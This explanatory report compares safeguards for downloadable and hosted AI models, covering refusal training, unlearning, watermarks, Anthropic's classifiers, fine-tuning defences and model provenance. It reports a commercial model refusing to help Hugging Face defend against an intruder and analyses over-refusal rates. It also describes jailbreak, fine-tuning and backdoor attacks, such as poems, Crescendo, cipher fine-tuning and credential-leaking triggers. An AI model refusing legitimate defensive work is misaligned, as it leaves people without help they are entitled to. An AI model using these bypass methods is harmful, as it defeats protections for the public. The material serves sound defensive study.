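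SaferAI compared two models, whereas DeepSeek compared one model in two settings. Claude's refusals could have come from its weights or from the service around them, so we can't infer from them how Claude would behave if its weights leaked. The result for GLM-5.2 is easier to interpret because it refused none of these tasks, so a user wouldn't need a jailbreak or fine-tuning. Z.ai can still add protections to its hosted service, but on these tasks the model had no visible safeguard that could have come with the download.

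The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), completed its own assessment on July 8 and reached a slightly milder verdict. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models, which implies that they blocked some. CAISI also found the model potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It tested only attacks through prompts, however, and noted that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are. A good jailbreak score for an open model is therefore useful mainly to companies that plan to keep the safeguards.

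These findings matter more because GLM-5.2 was capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. On this measure, a downloadable model without safeguards matched a hosted model with them after about four months.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, seems to have the same problem. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the work, so independent replication would be valuable. Because the researchers tested Claude with its safeguards on, the comparison shows what an attacker can get from each product,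 not how the two sets of weights differ.

Weak safeguards helped at least one defender. When an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, a commercial frontier model refused to assist with the defence. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. Safeguards on a hosted model can block legitimate requests, while a downloadable model lets people work without first persuading a provider.

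### Refusing, forgetting and never knowing

Trained refusal, unlearning and filtered training data all affect the weights, so their effects are still present in the model a user downloads. They differ in what the user has to do to get the dangerous capability back.

Training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in its weights. To undo the refusals, fine-tuning only needs to change when the model uses that knowledge, which takes far less training than teaching it a subject. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals by accident. Because refusals can be removed this way, the table groups trained refusal with filters, although refusal is in the weights and filters are separate code.

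Filtering the training data avoids this problem if the model never acquires the knowledge. The user then has to find suitable material and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent work that filtering out whole scientific or engineering domains can give durable protection, but that filtering for simple tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective, so a developer's statement that it filtered the data doesn't establish that the knowledge is missing.

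Unlearning is harder to classify because researchers use the word and related terms for different things. Some methods change the weights, while others leave them alone and hide the unwanted knowledge while the model is running. ERASE, described in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026), is an example of hiding. It was designed for classifiers, not generative models, and is included here only because it illustrates the distinction clearly.

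Suppose that a classifier has learned to label photographs by broad category, such as "cat", and its owner wants it to stop recognising Persian cats while it continues to recognise tabbies. ERASE first calculates, for each breed, how to alter the pixels of a photograph so that the classifier makes larger errors. It averages these directions over many photographs of the breed. Call the averaged direction for Persian cats *f* and the one for the other breeds *r*, both scaled to length 1. ERASE combines them into a single alteration,

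p = aƒ − br,

where a and b are two numbers that it tunes so that Persian cats lose their label and other cats keep theirs. When a new photograph x arrives, the classifier makes a first guess. If the guess is "cat", the system replaces x with

x′ = x + p‖x‖

and classifies it again. Here ‖x‖ is the overall magnitude of the pixel values, so the alteration grows with the image. If the first guess is anything else, the photograph stays as it was.

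The method leaves the weights unchanged. Chakrabarti and Baranwal call the result "functional forgetting" and say the objective is to "hide the effect of forgotten data rather than retrain it away". This can work for a prediction service, whose owner can alter each photograph before it reaches the classifier. But anyone who has the weights can feed in the original photograph x instead of the altered x′, and the classifier will recognise the Persian cat.

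Safe Latent Diffusion, a steering method for image generators, has the same weakness, so Kumar and colleagues excluded it from their comparison. A claim that a generator has "forgotten" something is therefore incomplete unless its developer says whether the weights changed.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets someone with the right detector recognise it as machine-made. The watermark can help a platform label a harmful picture or text, or help an investigator trace it, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making one.

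In text, a provider can add the pattern at the sampling step, when software picks the next token. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding token together divide the vocabulary into two halves, one of which we can call green. The software then picks green tokens somewhat more often than the model's probabilities alone would suggest. A reader notices nothing, but a detector that has the key can count the green tokens. If there are g of them among T tokens, the detector computes

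z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how far the count lies from the half one would expect by chance. With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7, and ordinary text would produce such a count less than once in ten million passages.

Sampling software can watermark text by choosing tokens in a detectable pattern, without changing the weights or the probabilities the model computes. A person who downloads the model can use any sampling software, and most people who write such software have no reason to add a watermark. The model's developer could publish its own watermarking software, but it would also have to publish the key. Anyone with the key could check whether they had removed the watermark, or add it to text that a human wrote.

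A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, for example by fine-tuning the model on its own watermarked text until its probabilities favour green tokens. Ordinary sampling software then produces marked text, and the user doesn't receive the key. In an image generator, the developer can train the decoder to put a pattern into every picture. Anyone who uses the model unmodified marks their output automatically. But if someone works out the key, the developer can't change it in copies already in circulation.

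A trained watermark is still vulnerable to anyone who can alter the model. A user may be able to replace a marked decoder with an unmarked one that accepts the same compressed representation. Removing the watermark from a text model takes more work, but probably not much. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and a watermark seems easy to remove this way because the user needs no rare or dangerous material. Ordinary human writing doesn't favour green tokens, so training on it should push the model's probabilities back towards normal. Someone who only wanted to adapt the model to legal drafting could remove the watermark by accident.

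Fine-tuning can make the watermark useless without removing it completely. If it reduced the share of green tokens from 70% to 55%, a 200-token passage would have a z-score of only 1.4, which is common in unmarked text. The detector would need about 3,200 tokens to reach the z-score that 200 tokens gave before, and most fake reviews and social media posts are far shorter than that. A developer who claims that a trained watermark is durable should therefore test it after fine-tuning on ordinary text, using passages as short as those it is meant to detect.

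## Protecting a model that stays on the provider's servers

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can use all the safeguards it would lose if users could download them. None of these safeguards stops every attack, so providers use several at once and hope that an attack that gets past one will fail at another. This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses, because a second filter that misses the same requests as the first adds little protection.

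### What each layer catches

Suppose someone wants a hosted text model to help with a chemical weapon. The provider's first chance to stop them comes when they open an account. An identity check can keep out someone the provider has already banned, but it can't recognise a newcomer with bad intentions or someone who logs in with a stolen password.

The input filter reads the request next. It stops an openly harmful request before the provider spends computing power on an answer. It can also catch an instruction to reply in code, which might make the reply unreadable to a later filter. Then the model may refuse. Refusal training covers many subjects, while filters often cover only a few. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a company may build an extra monitoring model for one category of misuse and leave other categories much easier to attack. The model's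 refusal could be the only obstacle to a request for threatening letters.

The output filter checks the answer while the model is generating it, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a random sample of prompts from people invited to attack a model. Without any safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%, adding an input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output filter as well lowered it to 0.5%. The attackers had written these prompts to get past a model that already refused harmful requests, so the sample probably understates how much refusal training helps against ordinary harmful requests.

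All of these layers can miss a weapons project that someone has split into harmless-looking questions. A review of the account's whole history may reveal the project, but by then the person has some of the answers. The provider can then ban the account, which blocks all further requests from it. As the earlier arithmetic showed, bans make further attempts more expensive but don't make them less likely to work.

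After a jailbreak succeeds, the provider repairs its safeguards by reproducing the jailbreak and training its filters to recognise it. It also has to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The capability score matters most, and a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a zero for it, however easy the jailbreak is to find. The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the scale yet.

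### Turning rules into a filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are input and output filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon.

Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training examples. A language model without safety training wrote questions for each category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals. To produce more examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased the existing ones, inserted them into known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. Finally, they added a large pool of ordinary harmless material and fine-tuned language models to distinguish harmful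 text from harmless text. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. If we call the estimate after token j pⱼ, the system stops the answer at token k when

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ) > threshold.

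The maximum matters because one high estimate ends the answer, even if later tokens would have made the answer look harmless. Training first corrects each estimate separately, which keeps the learning stable, and therefore only gradually shifts to correcting the running maximum.

### Results for the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got answers to all ten of the test's forbidden questions. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail and combined each person's reports, the best attacker had obtained answers to six.

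A programming error caused one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The classifier correctly flagged the answer, but the error let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards. A provider therefore has to test the whole service, not just the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project has many steps. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). A universal jailbreak removes this protection because a method that works at one step will probably work at the others.

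The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, about 19 of the 5,000 in the sample, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

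Combining the best results of the two systems would be misleading, because the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, while the low refusal rate belongs to the later version, which those attackers never targeted. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also needs qualifying, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one was found in a bug bounty programme.

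### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that questions and answers should not be judged separately. An attacker could scatter a request through a long harmless text, or have the model replace sensitive words with innocent ones, so that the answer meant little without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that such tricks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, one trick lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a trick that reduces the model's performance less.

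The researchers' solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the older pair of classifiers but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a cheap classifier that checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. Many false alarms from the cheap classifier are acceptable, because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

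In the final version, the low-compute classifier is a linear probe. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

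A single odd token could push the score up by chance, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design. In the table below, a "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

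| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing, using roughly 1% of what Claude Opus 4 needs to run, according to Anthropic. The improvement in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. If the system had been no better than the older pair, their 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The vulnerability counts are also too small to rank the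 three newer designs by robustness.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the 2025 version's 0.38%. The drop from the older pair in the table is about a third, and both intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

No attacker in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions, for either the final system or the two classifiers in sequence. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme tests only what its participants can do with the time and rewards on offer, so better-equipped attackers may find jailbreaks that they missed.

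### A guard for image prompts

Image services need a different kind of filter, because a harmful prompt may look like nonsense. Some attacks add strings of symbols that mean nothing to a reader but make the image generator produce, say, a sexual scene. A filter that looks for forbidden words won't catch these strings.

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examines the prompt after the generator's text encoder has turned it into numbers. In Stable Diffusion, the encoder produces a list of 768 numbers for each token, including a marker for the end of the prompt. Qi and colleagues found that the marker's list summarises the whole prompt and tends to differ noticeably between harmless and adversarial prompts. They trained a small neural network on about 16,000 of these lists to give each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1.

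SafeGuider sends any prompt that scores above 0.5 straight to the generator. For other prompts, it tries removing words until the rest scores at least 0.8 and still resembles the original, then generates a picture from the shortened prompt. Someone who words a harmless request badly therefore gets a usable picture instead of a refusal.

The recogniser missed at most 5.48% of harmful prompts in any test and wrongly flagged between 0.15% and 0.70% of harmless ones. On the set of prompts that gave the 5.48%, OpenAI's moderation filter missed 91%, though it is a general text filter and wasn't built for image prompts. GuardT2I, which was built for image prompts, missed about 25% of the same set. It also blocked between 48% and 73% of harmless prompts, far too many for a public service.

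SafeGuider added about 12 seconds to a process that took 65 seconds without it, mostly because it searches for words to remove. The rewriting removed only 82% to 93% of explicit content, depending on the test, so a provider mainly worried about sexual images might do better to refuse flagged prompts outright. Qi and colleagues assume that attackers know the generator and the defence in full, but SafeGuider is an external safeguard, so it suits only hosted services.

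### How long experts need

AISI measures hosted safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 trends report compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

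Protection varied a great deal between companies and between kinds of request. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) red team said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Less protected kinds of request took about 10 minutes. More capable models weren't necessarily safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in its robustness. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

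Results from 2026 suggest that hosted safeguards still fail against experts within hours. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, including tasks the model carried out in several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The earlier seven-hour result was for biology safeguards, so comparing the two doesn't show that progress has stopped.

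The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks it received, and AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI's failure to break GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict this, because its search only combined published techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak this way at about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The best safeguards on hosted models now seem to stop people who recombine known tricks, but not experts who invent new ones. Someone stopped by one company's safeguards can also try another company's model.

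AISI's times probably understate how long an outsider would need. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided models without some of their guardrails, showed the testers the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the rest one at a time. A criminal would have none of this help, but could wait for someone else to publish a working method.

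### Attacks that hosting invites

Someone attacking a hosted model has to work through its interface, which favours some methods over others. The table lists the main methods and the provider's best response to each.

| Attack | Countermeasure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, adjusted after each failure | Limits on blocked requests, and retraining on new jailbreaks | The idea can outlast a fix for one wording |
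| Splitting a harmful task into harmless requests | Review of whole conversations and account histories | The attacker can spread the pieces over several accounts or providers |
| Stolen or multiple accounts | Identity checks, and links between related accounts | A stolen account has an honest person's history |
| Learning about a filter from what it blocks | Review of patterns across many requests, and bans | The provider can't hide whether it has answered |

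*Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems simply by rewriting their requests as poems. A provider can train its filters on poems, but attackers can then try another style.

Splitting works similarly within one conversation. In 2024, Microsoft described Crescendo, a technique that starts with innocent questions and moves gradually towards forbidden material. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A filter that reads the whole conversation is more likely to detect the drift. It can't help if the attacker asks each question in a new conversation, so the provider also has to compare conversations.

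The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that learns about a filter only from whether it blocks each request. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. It raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with simple additional prompting. Against the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5, it took about 800,000 queries, cost $210 and scored 75.6%.

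AISI recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a better filter for single requests would still give the attacker the same kind of feedback. AISI ran the attack on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. If a provider blocked half of 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. That would be hard to hide, but an attacker who can get accounts for less than a dollar each might still be able to afford it. The method also took AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

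### Missed attacks and wrongly blocked users

A provider could stop more attacks by making its filters stricter, but this would also block more honest users. Because harmful requests are so rare, even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can block more honest requests than harmful ones.

Suppose that a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and that one in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 100 harmful exchanges. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's newest system refused. It then blocks 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so the probability that a blocked exchange is harmful is

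95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%.

The filter is right about 99.95% of harmless exchanges, yet 98% of the exchanges it blocks are harmless.

Suppose the provider makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless ones. Each day the filter stops four more harmful exchanges and blocks 33,000 more harmless ones. That might be worth it if one answer could help start an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome is an offensive joke. At the 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's prototype, the service would turn away 4.4 million exchanges a day.

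Using two filters in sequence eases the trade-off. In Anthropic's newest system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which would be 550,000 exchanges a day in this example. Only about 5,000 of those end in a refusal, and the other users never learn that their exchanges were flagged.

By the same arithmetic, a provider shouldn't ban people for a single blocked request. Suppose it bans them after three instead. An honest user who has 100 exchanges, each with a 0.05% chance of a wrongful block, has a 4.9% chance of at least one block but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more, while an attacker who keeps trying will soon reach three.

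A rule based on repeated blocks assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. A chemistry teacher asks about similar things every week, and the filter may make the same mistake each time. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The rule would therefore fall hardest on people with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

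### Access for vetted users

Providers can help these people through tiered access, which means verifying who users are and giving them different levels of access. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could prove its identity and get a version with looser biology filters, while the public kept the strict version. OpenAI's arrangement with AISI followed this principle, although it was for testing rather than everyday research.

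A provider can also restrict a whole model to vetted users. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that only a small number of organisations would get access to Claude Mythos, because the model could quickly find security flaws in software. OpenAI later said it would also share similar technology with only a limited group of partners. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement.

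Vetting establishes who opened an account but not who is using it now, and an account with fewer filters is worth more to a thief. The provider therefore has reason to monitor vetted accounts closely, even though it blocks fewer of their requests. Vetting also takes time and favours large organisations that the provider already knows. When a commercial model refused to help Hugging Face during the break-in of July 2026, looser access for security work might have solved the problem, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it before the attack.

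## Arrangements between a hosted service and a free download

Several arrangements fall between hosting a model and giving its weights away. A provider can let customers retrain a model that stays on its servers. A company can download an open-weight model and host it for others or for itself. A developer can install an encrypted copy on a customer's machine, so that the customer can run the model but can't read its weights. We can compare these arrangements by who sees the requests, who can change the weights and who can repair a failure.

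| Arrangement | Who sees the requests | Who can change the weights | Who can repair a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | The provider | The provider, using the customer's examples | The provider |
| Open model hosted by a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, for its own users |
| Open model run by a business for itself | The business | The business | The business |
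| Locked copy on a user's machine | Only the user, unless the software reports back | Nobody, while the lock holds | The developer, if it can withdraw the old copy |

### Hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads prompts paired with the answers it wants and chooses a few training settings. The provider trains a copy of its model on these examples and serves that copy to the customer. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) gives several legitimate reasons to fine-tune, such as teaching a model specialist knowledge or a particular output format.

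*Antibody* (2026) proposes a defence for these services. It considers a dataset that mixes ordinary examples with harmful requests and compliant answers. The customer may have included the harmful examples on purpose or by accident.

Providers usually screen a customer's fine-tuning dataset with a classifier and reject it if too many examples look harmful. They have to tolerate some flagged examples because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples. An honest customer with 5,000 examples would have about 25 flagged, and one who works on an unusual subject might have more, so the provider sets the limit at 100. A dataset with 50 openly harmful examples would then pass. The provider could delete the flagged examples instead of judging the dataset as a whole, but the classifier would still miss some harmful ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle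 of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks in which a very small share of harmful examples got past moderation and made nearly all the tested models comply with harmful requests.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

Even a dataset with no harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the customer's answers. For n examples with prompts xᵢ and desired answers yᵢ, the usual loss is

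L = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁ | x₁) + … + log P(yₙ | xₙ)].

The loss falls as the model assigns higher probabilities to those answers. No term in the loss measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If a change to the weights makes the model better at the customer's task and less likely to refuse, training will tend to make that change.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten benign examples led it to comply with 80.8% of harmful requests, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. Models have changed since then, but the 2026 survey still treats fine-tuning on purely benign data as a way to break safeguards.

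When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, the provider can help preserve the model's refusals by adding its own examples of refusals to the training data. If L is the loss on the customer's examples and R is the loss on the refusals, the provider minimizes L + λR instead of L alone, where λ sets how much the refusals count. If λ is too small, the model may still become less likely to refuse harmful requests. If it is too large, the model may learn the customer's task badly or start to refuse legitimate requests.

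Attackers can exploit the same weakness deliberately by spreading a harmful lesson over many examples. Some hide the lesson in a code that the model learns during training. In tests of such attacks, OpenAI's moderation filter, which wasn't designed to read codes, detected at most 0.2% of the coded harmful content. A better filter wouldn't fully solve the problem. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking examples one at a time is fundamentally limited, because every example in an attack can be harmless on its own.

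### Defences during and after training

The provider runs the training, so it can use defences that someone with downloaded weights could leave out. *Surgery* (2026) groups these defences by when they act. A provider can make the model's refusals more robust before any customer data arrives, limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour during training, or adjust the weights afterwards to restore the refusals. *Surgery* and *Antibody* each propose a method for use during training. *Antibody*'s method tries to reduce the influence of harmful examples on the weights.

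The provider can test the tuned model before serving it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) automates this with an auditor model, which reads the dataset, compares the original model with the tuned one, and bases its test questions on what it found in the data. If the examples seem to teach a code, for instance, the auditor can question the tuned model in that code. An ordinary safety test would use plain English and might get only refusals.

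The auditor detected 50% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless training jobs. If 10 of every 1,000 jobs were malicious, it would catch five of them and wrongly flag about ten harmless ones, which is few enough for employees to review. But if the provider bans each customer it catches, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of detection, an attacker needs only two accounts on average to get an attack past the auditor. The researchers say that attackers can still frequently evade the auditor, and that it needs to become cheaper.

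The provider can also monitor the model once it is in use. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compared several monitors on versions of Llama 3.1 70B that the researchers had fine-tuned, some for ordinary purposes and some to answer harmful requests in one of seven codes. One was a separate Claude model from 2024, and another was the tuned model itself, which the researchers asked to judge whether its input was harmful. The last was a linear probe, which reads the model's activations, as Anthropic's does. The table gives each monitor's worst result.

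| Monitor | Lowest accuracy, coded harmful requests | Lowest accuracy, models tuned for ordinary purposes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8% | 83.0% |
| The tuned model itself | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Probe | 96.8% | 99.6% |

A newer Claude model might do better. Asking the tuned model to check itself is risky even if it scores well, because the attacker chose its training data and could have trained it to approve harmful requests. The probe is harder to corrupt this way because the provider trains it separately. It also worked on codes that weren't in its training data when the researchers had trained it on other codes, but it did much worse when they trained it on plain text alone.

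The researchers didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it, so its high accuracy may not last. They also didn't train it on the kind of attack Davies and colleagues describe. A provider would be unwise to rely on the probe alone, but could combine it with screening and an audit.

If a tuned model turns out to be harmful, the provider can stop serving it immediately. It can also improve a filter once and apply it to every customer's model. Better refusal training is harder to apply because each customer's model has its own altered weights. The provider may have to retrain the tuned models one by one, and each customer may then need to check that its version still works.

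Fine-tuning services can also leak information. Some report loss values during training, and the 2026 survey describes how attackers can use these values to design attacks on closed models. A provider should therefore consider how much detail honest customers need. A rough progress report might be enough, although it would make a failed training run harder to diagnose.

### When another company hosts an open model

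When a company hosts an open-weight model, the only external safeguards are the ones that company adds. How safe Llama or DeepSeek is for a customer therefore depends partly on which company hosts it.

A hospital can buy answers from a cloud company or rent its computers. If the hospital sends prompts to a model that the company runs, the company can filter and log them. If the hospital rents a server and installs the model itself, it has to provide the filter, and the company may never inspect the prompts. In both cases, the model's developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers.

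Each host also has to make its own repairs. If ten companies host the same open model and each has an independent 90% chance of blocking a newly published jailbreak within a week, the chance that all ten do so is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). An attacker can look for a host that hasn't blocked it yet.

In October 2026, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA published guidance for organisations that deploy open-weight models. Microsoft's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes it as a shared classification of risks with advice on evaluations and controls. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. The companies stress that a system's risk depends on how the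 model is used and what safeguards surround it, not on openness alone.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers of control that a host can update quickly, including input filters, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. Retraining a model and distributing new weights may take too long when a new attack appears. The companies also advise hosts to watch for new variants of a model, changes to the sites that distribute it and newly reported weaknesses. Attackers can read the reports of these weaknesses too, so a host needs to act promptly.

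A business that hosts an open model itself may also have to bear the legal costs alone if it relies on a harmful or discriminatory answer. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, warns that such businesses may lack an indemnity, which is a provider's promise to cover certain legal claims.

In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes how the tools combine the shared risk definitions with tests and further training to correct weaknesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has added the risk classification to its safety index, which tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. Without the legitimate requests, a model could earn a high safety score by refusing everything.

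### Verifying a file before testing it

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise hosts to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a model file came from before testing what the model does. Several parties may handle an open model before a business downloads it, and any of them could have altered it.

Cryptographic signing lets a host detect such changes. The publisher computes a hash of the file, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs the hash with a private key. The host computes the hash of its own copy and uses the publisher's public key to check that the two hashes match. NVIDIA says it signs every model in its NIM packages, which bundle models with the software to run them. The guidance tells organisations to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

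Behavioural tests can't replace this check, because someone may have added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into a copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. When the researchers used the model as a coding assistant, it leaked a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. If a trigger appears in one of every ten million ordinary prompts, a host that tests 100,000 prompts has only about a 1% chance of finding it.

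The change to the weights can also be tiny. Help Net Security describes another experiment, by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, in which a backdoor altered about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A signature check would detect this as easily as a change to every parameter.

A host also has a practical reason to check a model's file before testing its behaviour. Many developers have distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the file, so testing first might let an attacker into the host's systems. Websites that distribute models often scan for malicious files, but F5 Labs warns against treating a scan as a guarantee.

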